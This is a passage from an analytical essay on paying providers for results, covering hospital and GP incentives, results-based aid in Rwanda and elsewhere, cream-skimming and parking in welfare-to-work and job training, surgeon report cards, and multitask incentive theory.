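| Value-Based Purchasing, heart failure | −0.21 | −0.53 to +0.11 |
| Value-Based Purchasing, pneumonia | −0.43 | −0.71 to −0.15 |
| Advancing Quality, heart attack | −0.6 | −1.7 to +0.4 |
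| Advancing Quality, heart failure | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.6 |
| Advancing Quality, pneumonia | −1.9 | −3.0 to −0.9 |

Pneumonia is the exception in both later schemes, and chance probably doesn't explain either result. A fall of 1.9 percentage points would mean 19 fewer deaths among every 1,000 patients, which is a lot for a bonus of a few per cent. But a hospital can also change its figures by changing which patients it codes as having pneumonia. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed up the English scheme with data on 1.8 million admissions and found that its hospitals did not keep their early advantage on the conditions it paid for.

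### Why did health improve so little?

Supporters' most common explanation is that the bonuses were too small. Justin Dimick, the senior researcher on the Michigan study, thinks the incentives in Value-Based Purchasing were probably too small and the measures too complex. GAO found that most hospitals gained or lost less than 0.5% a year. *Size of the Financial Incentives in Medicare's Skilled Nursing Facility Value-Based Purchasing* (2025) reports that in a similar Medicare scheme for nursing facilities, the median adjustment was a loss of $10,336, or 0.15% of average operating income. Hospital readmissions didn't change under that scheme, which is unsurprising given how little money was at stake.

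But this can't explain the British result, because British practices had up to a quarter of their income at stake. A supporter could answer that the reward for improving matters more than the total at stake, and a practice with 97% of its points has almost nothing left to gain. That is a fair criticism of the targets, and it means that paying more per point would have achieved little.

Improvement that began before the payments explains more. It made the simple comparison of British deaths with those in other countries misleading, and it complicates studies of treatment too. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a study by Serumaga and colleagues that followed 400,000 British patients with high blood pressure month by month for seven years. The share starting drug treatment was already rising slightly when the payments began, and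 the payments had no detectable effect. The American Hospital Association (2017) defended Value-Based Purchasing on similar grounds, arguing that the null result "should not be surprising" because hospitals had been publishing many of the programme's measures for years. But if publication had already brought the easy improvements, a buyer has less reason to pay for them.

Some of the processes that earned payment also had little to do with health. British practices could earn points for recording whether a patient smoked and offering help to quit, even if no one quit. Jha gave KFF Health News the American example of written discharge instructions, which studies had found to have no effect on readmissions.

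Weak links between the rewarded measures and health only partly explain the results, because trials support many of the British indicators. Researchers had used such trials to predict that the Quality and Outcomes Framework would prevent 11 deaths per 100,000 people in 2004. Premier did pay for survival after heart attacks and bypass surgery, but deaths among those patients changed no differently from deaths among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, whose survival it didn't reward. In the Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012), Arnold Epstein, who worked on the study with Jha, replied that the incentives were small and outcomes were not the main focus. So Premier is weak evidence about what a large payment for survival would do.

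Poor data can account for much of the remaining gap between gains in process scores and gains in health. A practice can raise its score by recording care that it already gave, without improving the patient's health. Death records don't depend on how carefully a family doctor records care. If much of the first-year gain was better recording, we would expect process scores to jump, intermediate outcomes to improve a little and deaths to stay on trend. The British studies found roughly this pattern.

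### Payment schemes after twenty years

Two reviews describe the same pattern in the wider literature. *General practice incentives* (2026) draws on 14 earlier reviews of care quality and finds that mixing performance pay with other kinds of payment is likely to bring small improvements, mainly in processes and intermediate outcomes, but that there is insufficient evidence of better health. *From Volume to Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about primary care and rates the certainty of the evidence from very low to moderate.

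*General practice incentives* also finds some evidence that performance pay works better alongside other measures, such as publishing results or helping staff to improve. Ho and colleagues suggest combining performance pay with professional education and regular feedback. They note that England has begun paying practices to take part in quality improvement programmes, but say this needs further evaluation.

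England is still enlarging the Quality and Outcomes Framework, although *The future role of the GP Quality and Outcomes Framework in England* (Majeed and Molokhia, 2023) reports that many family doctors want to cut it back or abolish it. The total rose from 564 points in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025) to 582 in its 2026/27 guidance (2026). Pulse Today's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* values the 18 extra points at about £25m, which would put the whole scheme at roughly £800m a year. NHS England imposed the changes after doctors' representatives rejected the contract, according to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026).

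NHS England says that the changes should improve clinical outcomes, but much of the new money pays for processes. One new indicator requires practices to complete all eight recommended checks for patients with diabetes, and another supports referrals to weight management programmes. Practices that miss the existing childhood vaccination targets can now earn money for a sustained improvement in uptake, which gives them a reason to try even if their rates are far below those targets. But improvement is measured against a historical baseline, so practices would also earn money from a national rise in vaccination.

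## Did aid paid on results produce more results?

British family doctors and American hospitals already had staff, drugs and budgets when their bonuses began. Clinics in poor countries often have no operating budget of their own, so a bonus may be the first money they can spend as they choose. If care then improves, the cause could be the extra money itself or having to earn it. Aid projects have separated these effects better than schemes in richer countries, because in several countries researchers compared clinics on bonuses with clinics that got extra money without conditions.

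*Cash on Delivery* (Birdsall, Savedoff and Mahgoub, 2010) proposes a form of results-based aid in which a donor pays a poor country's government a fixed sum for each additional child who completes primary school, with no restrictions on how the government spends the money. UHC2030's *Center for Global Development* (2013) gives the example of $100 for every child above the expected number who finishes and takes a test. The government could earn the money by hiring teachers, serving school lunches or doing something the donor had not considered.

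Birdsall and colleagues argue that donors and governments keep repeating approaches that don't work, partly because their goals conflict and partly because they lack reliable information about results. A donor that pays per graduate can stop approving the recipient's budgets. Birdsall and Savedoff, quoted in Clist's *Payment by results in international development* (2018), expect the benefit to come from a better relationship between donor and recipient, not from a stronger incentive. So a donor that keeps control of the method would lose most of the benefit they expect.

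### Rwanda's clinics

In 2005 Rwanda's government decided to pay primary health centres bonuses for 14 services for mothers and children, on top of their normal budgets. The bonuses ranged from $0.09 for a woman's first prenatal visit to $4.59 for a birth at the centre. The government multiplied each centre's total by a quality score between 0 and 1. Auditors made unannounced visits every quarter to compare each centre's reports with its records. In 2008 the health ministry interviewed about 1,000 patients and found that less than 5% of reporting was false.

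Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, studied 166 centres during the rollout. In 2006, 80 of them started earning bonuses, while the other 86 stayed on ordinary funding for almost two more years. Each quarter, the government raised the budgets of those 86 by the average bonus the first group had earned.

This matching money made the trial unusually informative. The bonuses raised the centres' spending by 22%, according to an earlier version of the study, *Paying Primary Health Care Centers for Performance in Rwanda* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2010). Both groups put about three quarters of the extra money into staff pay. If only one group had received the increase, its care might have improved simply because its staff were better paid. Because both groups received it, the remaining difference between them was whether the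 money depended on results.

The table compares changes over the two years in the areas served by the two groups.

| Outcome | Starting level, bonus group | Effect of making payment conditional | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in a health facility | 35% | +8.1 points | +1.5 to +14.6 |
| Preventive visit in past four weeks, child under 2 | 21% | +11.9 points | +4.1 to +19.8 |
| Preventive visit in past four weeks, child aged 2 to 4 | 8% | +11.1 points | +5.9 to +16.2 |
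| Tetanus vaccine during prenatal care | 71% | +5.1 points | −0.2 to +10.3 |
| Any prenatal care | 95% | +0.2 points | −2.1 to +2.5 |
| Four or more prenatal visits | 18% | +0.8 points | −6.3 to +7.9 |
| Child aged 12 to 23 months fully vaccinated | 68% | −5.5 points | −18.4 to +7.4 |

Prenatal consultations also followed the national guidelines more closely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Basinga and colleagues think that centres responded most where the payment was high and they controlled the work. Centres were paid well for births, and some enlisted community health workers to encourage women to come in. They earned only $0.18 for a child's check-up, but another $1.83 for referring a malnourished child to hospital, and nearly half of Rwandan children had stunted growth. By contrast, a centre could earn only $0.37 for a woman's four prenatal visits, and had to persuade her to start them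 earlier in pregnancy. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers devised it to fit eight outcomes after seeing the results.

Before the scheme, 35% of women gave birth in a facility. Adding the scheme's eight percentage points gives 43%, so at least four in five of the births that earned a bonus would probably have taken place in a facility anyway. At the full price of $4.59 per birth, each additional facility birth therefore cost about $24 in bonuses. The true figure is higher because facility births were rising in both groups.

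The trial has some weaknesses. A coin toss assigned districts to the two groups, but the government then redrew district boundaries, and the researchers had to switch eight districts between groups. The 2010 version of the paper therefore calls the design "quasi-experimental". The centres were in only 19 districts, and the study didn't measure whether mothers or children became healthier. The bonus group's reports also went through quarterly audits, so the comparison tests payment and checking together. The researchers reply that more supervision should have improved cheap services as well as expensive ones.

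### The same money without conditions

Donors and governments have invested more than $2.5bn in similar clinic schemes since the late 2000s. The World Bank report *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. All five had tried bonuses alongside what the Bank calls direct facility financing, in which clinics receive money regardless of results and decide how to use it.

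In the Bank's comparison, bonuses and unconditional money both often improved on ordinary funding. Bonuses did better than unconditional money only on births in health facilities, even when the unconditional schemes paid out considerably less. The result on births agrees with the Rwandan trial, but the comparison includes Rwanda's data, so the two findings are not fully independent. Rwanda's other large gain was in preventive visits for children, which are not among the comparison's ten measures.

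On this evidence, most of the improvement came from the money and from what came with it in both kinds of scheme, including supervision and control over spending. Making payment conditional brought some further improvement for births, which are easy to count and usually pay well. In a Nigerian example from de Walque and colleagues, a clinic might receive $12 for a birth and $1.20 for a prenatal visit.

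Their study of prenatal consultations in five African countries helps to explain why conditions added so little elsewhere. Health workers carried out only 50–60% of the steps that the World Health Organization considers essential. They had the knowledge and equipment to perform at most a third of the steps they missed. A bonus can encourage a worker to use a blood pressure cuff that the clinic already has, but a clinic without one needs money to buy it, and that money can be unconditional. In Cameroon and Nigeria, some of the largest gains were in equipment and supplies, while the bonus schemes did little to reduce the number of steps that workers could have performed but skipped.

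Bonuses may also work by showing staff which services matter, and de Walque and colleagues report evidence from Argentina and Nigeria that this may be mostly how performance pay works. If so, a health ministry might get some of the same effect by publishing each clinic's figures, without paying outsiders to verify every claim. The Bank's researchers recommend that unconditional schemes track spending and quality publicly.

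The comparison does not isolate the effect of paying for results in every country. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* describes a trial in which clinics on bonuses could give up to 60% of the money to staff, while clinics with unconditional funding could spend it only on operations. The difference between the two groups therefore combines the effect of the payment condition with that of a pay rise. Performance pay can also reduce staff income. Clist cites a scheme in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose poor design cut health workers' take-home pay by an average of 34%.

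A comparison in northern Uganda, also reported by Clist, was more favourable to performance pay. Non-profit clinics on results-based funding earned 50% of the available performance points, compared with 20% in a nearby region with conventional funding. But the funding was not assigned at random, and the two regions may have differed in other ways.

The latest Cochrane review, *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021), found 59 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of healthcare services*, reports that pay-for-performance schemes may have both positive and negative effects on the services they target, and may also help services they don't pay for. This finding is too broad to guide a donor. As Clist points out, evaluations typically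 mix the effect of extra money with the effect of the payment method, so combining more evaluations won't separate the two.

### Paying governments for exam results

Cash on delivery was designed to pay whole governments, which can change far more than a clinic can. DFID, then Britain's aid department, tested a version of it in education in Ethiopia and Rwanda, in pilots that both ended in 2015. Each pilot paid the national government according to how many pupils sat key exams. Ethiopia could also earn money for additional pupils who passed, and Rwanda for improvements in teachers' English.

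Clist reports that independent evaluators found little sign of an effect in either country. In Ethiopia, they concluded that changes in performance were not "reasonably attributable" to the pilot. In Rwanda, the payments had "no consistent effect" on how many students completed school. The Rwandan finding is stronger because the evaluators' statistical model accurately predicted results they hadn't used to build it.

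The measures were also poor. Ethiopia's exams were graded on a curve, so the pass rate shouldn't have risen even if every pupil had learned more. It rose after the exam agency changed its calculations, and DFID paid for the increase. In Rwanda, teachers sat different English tests under different conditions from year to year. Clist describes a similar problem at Gavi, the international vaccine fund, where countries over-reported vaccinations once payment depended on them.

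The evaluators thought the Ethiopian incentive was too small for such a complicated and short scheme, and heard similar complaints in Rwanda, whose government was already trying to increase enrolment. Smaller recipients, such as individual teachers, can be easier to motivate, because a teacher can respond by preparing better lessons, while a ministry has to change what thousands of teachers do. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Is A Pay-For-Performance Model For Teachers Effective In Improving Educational Outcomes*, a separate study in Rwanda, reports that performance contracts for individual teachers improved their performance and did not harm recruitment.

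Clist reviewed eight programmes with a total cost of about £1.7bn, including the two pilots. Clinics in several countries gained more control over their work, but outside those schemes Clist found little evidence that paying for results gave recipients more freedom. DFID's approval procedures were a major reason. In a large programme for girls' education, where about 10% of charities' funding depended on results, the charities tended to avoid risks instead of trying new methods, and found it slow and cumbersome to get changes to their plans approved.

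None of the eight programmes fully matched the design that Birdsall and Savedoff proposed, so supporters can say that nobody has properly tested it. Clist considers this defence naive because the obstacles, such as short agreements and a reluctance to withhold money, affect all aid. Devex's *How results-based financing failed to live up to the hype* reports similar difficulties, with donors often unable to give up enough control for political or bureaucratic reasons. Cash on delivery might still work for a donor that could do so, but it isn't much use to most donors because it requires them to act in ways they usually don't.

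### Educate Girls, year by year

Educate Girls, an Indian charity, was the provider in the first development impact bond for education. From 2015 to 2018 it worked in 166 government schools in Rajasthan, where its staff and volunteers brought out-of-school girls into classrooms and helped children with Hindi, English and maths. The foundation of the Swiss bank UBS invested about $270,000. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay up to $422,000 for results, according to Brookings (2018). About 80% of the payments depended on learning and 20% on enrolment.

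IDinsight, a non-profit evaluation firm, verified the results for both learning and enrolment. It measured learning through a randomised trial that compared children's progress in villages with and without the programme. For enrolment, Educate Girls went door to door to list out-of-school girls, and IDinsight visited schools and homes to check a sample, according to the Government Outcomes Lab's *Educate Girls*. The enrolment measure had no control group, so it did not adjust for girls who would have enrolled anyway.

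| By the end of | Enrolment | Share of three-year learning target |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 44% of out-of-school girls | 23% |
| Year 2 | 88% of target | 50% |
| Year 3 | 116% of target (92% of the girls identified) | 160% |

After the first year, the investor had recovered about 40% of its money, according to Devex's *A look inside the Educate Girls development impact bond*. The bond later repaid the investor, whose gain CIFF capped at $152,000. IDinsight's *Educate Girls DIB Final Evaluation Report* (2018) found that children in the programme gained 8,940 more learning levels over three years than those in the control group. A learning level is one step on a basic test of reading or arithmetic.

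Most of that gain came in the third year. Staff told Giving Compass that the programme averaged about 1,400 levels a year in its first two years and achieved nearly 6,000 in its third. At the earlier pace, it would have reached only about 75% of the target. *The Educate Girls DIB exceeded its goals* (Saldinger, 2018) describes the first year as a scramble to get started and the second as "full of stops and starts".

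Educate Girls (2018) and its partners say the contract let the charity innovate and achieve more than a traditional grant would have. Yearly test results may well have helped it correct mistakes. But, as in the American bond trials, no control group received the same programme funded by a grant. The bond was also very small for the effort it took to arrange, a common problem with development bonds.

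### Sierra Leone and Ghana

The Education Outcomes Fund, which helps governments pay for results in schools, has tried outcome contracts on a much larger scale. Its $18m programme in Sierra Leone began in 2022 and aimed to help 134,000 children in 325 primary schools, according to Save the Children's *National learning event*. Each of the five providers used its own methods and had its own randomised control group.

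*Challenge Accepted* (Castellnou, 2025), the fund's own account, reports that the programme's final learning gains were larger than those of roughly 70% of comparable programmes worldwide. Progress was strongest in maths, and it came while learning was declining nationally. Castellnou acknowledges that the programme doesn't definitively prove that paying for outcomes is a better way to fund education.

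One provider, Save the Children, has published its results in unusual detail. *The results are out!* (Turner, 2026) reports that children in its schools finished about two thirds of a school year ahead in maths but showed no significant gain in English. The maths result would rank between the 80th and 90th percentiles of numeracy programmes in poorer countries. Yet the charity missed its combined targets for both girls and boys in the third year, received only part of the final payment and won't recover its whole budget. Three of the other four providers achieved larger gains under the same kind of contract, so results must have depended heavily on what each provider did in its schools.

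*Learning from the Sierra Leone Education Innovation Challenge* (Turner, 2026) finds that learning per dollar across all five providers was slightly below the median for education programmes. Turner says that Save the Children can't tell whether a grant would have been more or less cost-effective. The charity's team became more focused on outcomes, but the annual evaluation arrived too late, and with too little detail, to guide its plans for the next year. Turner would like to try contracts that pay extra for good results instead of paying less for bad ones.

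Ghana's larger programme may add to the evidence. Edwards (2023), in *Ghana launches $30M education outcomes fund to get kids into school*, reports goals of returning 70,000 children to school and improving learning for 98,000. ISSER, the Ghanaian institute responsible for the fieldwork, says the final survey of 820 schools was planned for January to March 2026, but the results are not yet public. For now, only providers' counts are available. One provider, Plan International Ghana, says that 4,008 children graduated from its catch-up classes and 3,607 then enrolled in school, according to BusinessGhana's *Over 6,000 children gain literacy support, 4,000 transition to school*. The enrolment figure includes any children who would have enrolled without the classes.

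## Who is left out when providers are paid per success?

When a contract pays for every trainee who finds work, whether or not the course helped, some trainees are much more profitable for the provider than others. Suppose a provider spends $400 on each trainee and earns $1,000 for each one who finds work.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without help | 65% | 5% |
| Chance of success with help | 70% | 20% |
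| Successes that help adds, per 100 people | 5 | 15 |
| Average payment per person | $700 | $200 |
| Provider's profit or loss per person | +$300 | −$200 |

The provider makes $300 on each easy case and loses $200 on each hard one, although its help does three times as much good in the hard ones. The payer also gets poor value, because it pays $70,000 for 100 easy cases and gets only five successes that would not have happened anyway, at $14,000 each.

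A provider that can choose its clients will sign up the easy cases, a practice called cream-skimming. If it has to accept everyone, it can enroll the hard cases and do little for them, which is called parking. A parked hard case brings in $50 on average, because one in 20 succeeds without help. Neither practice requires bad motives, since a charity that loses $200 on every hard case it tries to help will eventually run out of money.

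Paying more for hard cases gives the provider a reason to help only if helping earns more than doing nothing. At $2,000 per success, the provider breaks even on a hard case it helps but makes $100 on one it ignores. Helping becomes more profitable only above $2,667, when the extra 15 percentage points in the chance of success are worth more than the $400 they cost. The provider can also earn more by ignoring easy cases. At the original price, it would make $650 on an easy case it ignored and $300 on one it helped. So the payer also needs some way to check that people receive a service.

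### Britain's Work Programme

In June 2011 the British government launched the Work Programme for people who had usually been out of work for nine to 12 months. It expected to refer 2.1 million people and spend £2.8bn. Contractors received a small fee for each person at first, a larger payment once that person had worked for three or six months, and further payments every four weeks while the work lasted. They could use almost any method.

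Each area had two or three main contractors, and the government referred people to them at random. Contractors could not turn away unpromising applicants, but they could still decide how much to spend on each one.

To discourage parking, the government sorted people into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they claimed, and paid more for jobs in the harder groups. It also relied on contractors' own promises of a minimum service. According to the National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014), contractors planned in their bids to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. They later cut this to £630, less than the £870 they expected to spend on each person in the largest group of jobseekers, who were easier to help.

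Of the disability claimants who had completed the programme, 11% had found lasting work, half the 22% the government had expected. That shortfall may explain most of the cut in spending. If half as many people find work, a contractor earns half as much per participant from job payments. Lower spending could then reduce the success rate further. Contractors also gave other reasons, including that people referred later were less ready for work, and they thought group sessions and less frequent contact suited these people better.

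The minimum service did little to counter this. The 18 contractors proposed 212 standards between them, and the government couldn't monitor them effectively. A check of case files found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor in the previous two months. But the sample included people who had already left the programme, so we can't tell from this figure how many were parked.

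*Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) quotes a subcontractor who described sorting clients into green, amber and red. Green clients came in once or twice a week, while red ones might get a phone call once a month. Staff were "not using the word parking because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening".

Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, reached the same conclusion in *Work programme* (2014). Its chair said that higher payments had not stopped contractors from parking harder cases, and noted that almost 90% of disability claimants had not moved into jobs. The 90% figure is weaker evidence, because an earlier programme had got only about 12% of similar claimants into work. The Work Programme therefore failed to improve their prospects but didn't clearly worsen them.

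### Why benefit type was a poor guide

Two people can claim the same benefit and have very different chances of finding work, since one may have lost a job last year while the other has poor health and little recent experience. The minister responsible, Chris Grayling, said he had wanted groups that were "easy to understand, where there was no scope for debate and discussion".

Carter and Whitworth used a national household survey to test whether the payment groups predicted who would find lasting work. They identified people who would have fallen into four of the nine groups, which together made up about 90% of referrals, and followed 528 of them for roughly a year. The groups were almost no help in predicting who would succeed. A statistical model that used more of people's characteristics did much better. About 37% of the tenth it rated most likely to succeed found lasting work, compared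 with less than 2% of the tenth it rated least likely.

Each tenth contained only about 50 people, and the researchers appear to have tested the model on the same people they used to build it, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even a much smaller gap would matter, because at a single price, a 37% chance is worth more than 18 times as much to a contractor as a 2% chance. Carter and Whitworth conclude that the groups, which were meant to remove the incentive to select, may have built it in.

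Contractors could see these differences, and many sorted clients with their own systems instead of the government's. Some told researchers that people in a harder group could be more ready for work than their label suggested, according to Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of work programme research suggests*. Such clients would be especially profitable, because the contractor would earn the higher fee for a hard case with an easy case's chance of success.

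### Who applied for American job training

A provider's clients can look unusually promising even if the provider has done nothing to select them. The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 600 local centres that trained people on low incomes. A centre that met its targets for trainees' employment and wages could receive up to 20–30% more than its regular budget. Unlike the Work Programme's contractors, centres could choose among applicants. States could use a federal formula to adjust a centre's targets for the kinds of people it served and the local economy.

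*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reviews the evidence on whether training centres picked the applicants most likely to succeed. In Tennessee, 70.7% of trainees got jobs, while a model predicted 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. But that nine-point gap reflects the choices of eligible people as well as staff. Many people with stable, low-paid work qualified for training but had little reason to want it, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme.

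Research at four centres separated these stages. Among accepted applicants, those who were black, poorer, less educated or without recent work were less likely to enroll. Staff had the most influence at this point, so Heckman and colleagues treat the result as evidence of skimming, although some people may have dropped out by choice. Staff at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, apparently because they cared more about helping the neediest than about the bonus, but this was only one centre.

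Skimming also did less damage than the worked example suggests. In a randomised trial at 16 centres, Heckman and colleagues compared the earnings of women offered training with those of women at the same earnings rank in a control group. In the bottom fifth, women in both groups earned nothing over 18 months. Between there and the top tenth, the gain from training was roughly constant. If that is right, a centre that picked a woman with good prospects over one with moderate prospects gave up little total benefit.

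The method assumes that training doesn't change the order in which people rank by earnings. Comparisons between groups, such as welfare recipients and others, showed few statistically significant differences but were too imprecise to rule out large ones. In a 2011 chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith again found little sign that skimming made training less efficient, and thought it might have made it slightly more so. On their evidence, the main objection to skimming is unfairness. The law said training should go to people who could benefit and were "most in need", but some people meet only one of those criteria.

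Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, find that performance systems led to cream-skimming and mostly did not increase the benefit of training. This is less reassuring, but the two accounts are compatible, because centres can favour promising applicants without changing the total gain much.

Rewarding early results also gave centres a poor way to find the people who would gain most. Heckman and colleagues compared 43 overlapping groups of trainees, defined by traits such as age and education. Groups with better wages and employment soon after training did not reliably gain more from it over the next 18 or 30 months, and in many comparisons they gained less. One possible reason is that successful training encourages some people to keep studying, which lowers their earnings at first.

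### Surgeons and sicker patients

Public rankings, like payments per success, can lead providers to avoid difficult cases. From December 1990, New York published hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and later those of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the data don't record. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

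*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, and measured illness by their hospital care in the previous year. After the report cards began, bypass patients in those two states were 4–5% less ill than trends elsewhere would have predicted. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such change.

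Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation. Healthier patients received more bypass surgery and benefited slightly. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Deaths in this group rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other. Among bypass patients alone, the death rate fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had found similar falls and credited the report cards with large improvements in care.

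In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Later work by Chen and Meinecke also found patient selection when results were public, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012).

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers at most four years after the report cards first appeared, so it would miss improvements that took longer, such as weaker surgeons giving up bypass operations.

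### Paying more for harder cases

Price tiers work better if the payer can predict who will be hard to help. From 2009, Australia sorted jobseekers into four payment streams using a statistical score called the Job Seeker Classification Instrument. Carter and Whitworth recommended a similar approach for Britain, with perhaps three groups based on people's predicted chances of finding work.

Better prediction didn't solve the problem in Australia, where successive governments revised the system in response to parking, misclassification and gaming by providers. The Parliament of Australia's *Supporting jobseekers and employers* reports that the economist Jeff Borland told a parliamentary inquiry that if there are too few categories, providers can pick the easiest people within each one. He said that adding categories complicates funding and leads to more classification errors.

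The inquiry reported in November 2023, and the Parliament of Australia's *Critique and analysis of the current Australian system* concluded that "full marketisation has failed". The previous government had already taken back a large share of the caseload when it set up the current system, Workforce Australia, in which people judged ready for work mostly use a government website. This leaves providers with fewer easy cases, much as a company might let AI settle its simplest customer queries and leave the rest to staff. Providers' success rates would therefore fall even if their work was as good as before. The government responded to the inquiry in July 2024 but left details and timing for later, according to Greatest Good's *Rebuilding employment services*.

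Carter and Whitworth also describe a price that rises with the number of successes, which avoids the need to classify people. It is based on the assumption that easy cases succeed first. In the worked example, a provider with 50 easy and 50 hard cases could expect 37 or 38 successes if it helped only the easy ones, and 45 if it helped everyone. The payer could offer a modest price for each of the first 38 successes and more than $2,667 for each one after that. But the payer has to forecast that threshold, and in a strong job market the provider might pass it with easy cases alone.

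### Paying for progress

Some hard cases won't find a job before the contract ends, but they may get closer to one. A payer can reward this "distance travelled". Suppose it pays an extra $500 for each completed work placement, and 60% of hard cases complete one with the provider's help. The provider then earns an average of $300 more per person, which turns the $200 loss into a $100 profit, more than the $50 from parking.

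When a payer rewards steps such as placements, it has to trust that they lead to the outcome it wants. A provider can favour steps that are easy to complete, or people who will complete them quickly. If the provider also records where each person starts, it gains by recording a low starting point, because any progress then looks larger. People often seek help when things are at their worst, so many will make some progress without the provider's help.

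The Educate Girls bond, which paid mainly for children's progress on a test, avoided some of these problems by using outside testing and a control group. It shows that paying for progress is workable, but no version of the bond paid only for children who passed, so we can't tell how much selection it prevented. Medicare has also begun setting targets from each patient's own starting point in one of its schemes for technology companies.

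The Parliament of Australia's *Commissioning, funding and regulatory culture* favours combining progress payments with upfront fees and smaller payments for outcomes. Upfront fees give providers a reason to accept hard cases but not to help them. If the provider in the example receives $300 for each person who signs up, it makes $100 on a hard case it helps and $350 on one it parks. A payer that relies on fees therefore has to enforce a minimum level of service.

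### Assigning cases and counting everyone

Random assignment, as in the Work Programme, gives contractors in the same area a similar mix of people, so the payer can compare their results fairly. It also stops contractors from choosing their clients, but they avoided this restriction by rationing help after people had arrived. Carter and Whitworth report that participants often didn't know what service they were entitled to or how to complain. The National Audit Office recommended checking minimum standards separately for each payment group, because an overall average can hide neglect of the hardest cases.

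A provider can't improve its figures by rejecting people if the payment metric covers everyone who was eligible, as it did in Peterborough. Dranove and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals. If a report card covers every heart attack patient, a surgeon can't improve the hospital's score by refusing to operate on the sickest.

California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection there. But those reports used cruder data and may have had little influence on doctors, so this is only weak evidence that reporting by illness prevents selection. Providers can also try to change who counts as eligible. Hospitals, for example, can change which patients they code as having pneumonia.

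Counting everyone works best with a baseline. A payer that stops paying for deadweight, meaning successes that would have happened anyway, can afford a higher price for each additional success. At $4,000 per additional success, helping 100 hard cases costs $40,000 and brings in $60,000 for the 15 successes it adds. Helping 100 easy cases costs the same but brings in only $20,000 for the 5 it adds. The hard cases are now the profitable ones, so the provider has a reason to start with them.

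People whom the service can't help much would still be left out. In the American trial, training made no difference to the earnings of the bottom fifth of women, so a contract that paid for added earnings would give a centre no reason to train women like them. A government that wants to serve them anyway has to pay for the service rather than for results.

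## What happens to a measure once payment depends on it?

A provider that a city pays for each trainee who keeps a job for 26 weeks can raise the number it reports in several ways. Its staff might spend more time finding vacancies and less time teaching. This is honest refocusing, because the jobs are real and the provider reports them accurately. The provider might instead pay a friendly employer to keep trainees until week 26 and then let them go, which is gaming: it stays within the rules but gives the city little of what it wanted. If the provider invents payslips, it commits fraud. The number of jobs on the invoice goes up in all three cases, so the city can't tell from that number alone which one happened.

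Metric narrowing is the shift of effort toward what a contract pays for and away from work that the payer values but doesn't pay for. It can happen without any dishonesty, in which case an auditor who checks every payslip will find nothing wrong.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay on a measure other than the payer's own objective. A simplified model shows the main result.

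Suppose the training provider puts effort a₁ into finding vacancies and a₂ into teaching. Three quantities depend on that effort:

- The value to the city is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂.
- The payment metric is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.
- The cost to the provider is |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last.

The city pays a fixed fee plus a rate b for each unit of the metric. The provider earns most by choosing a = bg, which means it works on each task in proportion to that task's weight in the metric. The surplus, or the value of the work minus its cost, is then b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2. It is largest when

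b = (f·g)/(g·g)

If the city values both tasks equally, f = (1,1). The ideal effort is one unit on each task, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. If the metric counts only jobs, g = (1,0) and the best rate is 1. The provider then puts one unit of effort into vacancies and none into teaching, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½. A higher rate would reduce the surplus further, because the extra job-hunting would cost more than it is worth and the provider would still do no teaching.

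The table compares this metric with three others. The last metric in the table also rises when the provider pads the count, which does not benefit the city.

| What raises the metric | Best rate | Effort on vacancies, teaching, padding | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies and teaching equally | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 100% |
| Vacancies, and teaching at half weight | 1.2 | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 90% |
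| Vacancies only | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| Vacancies and padding equally | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 25% |

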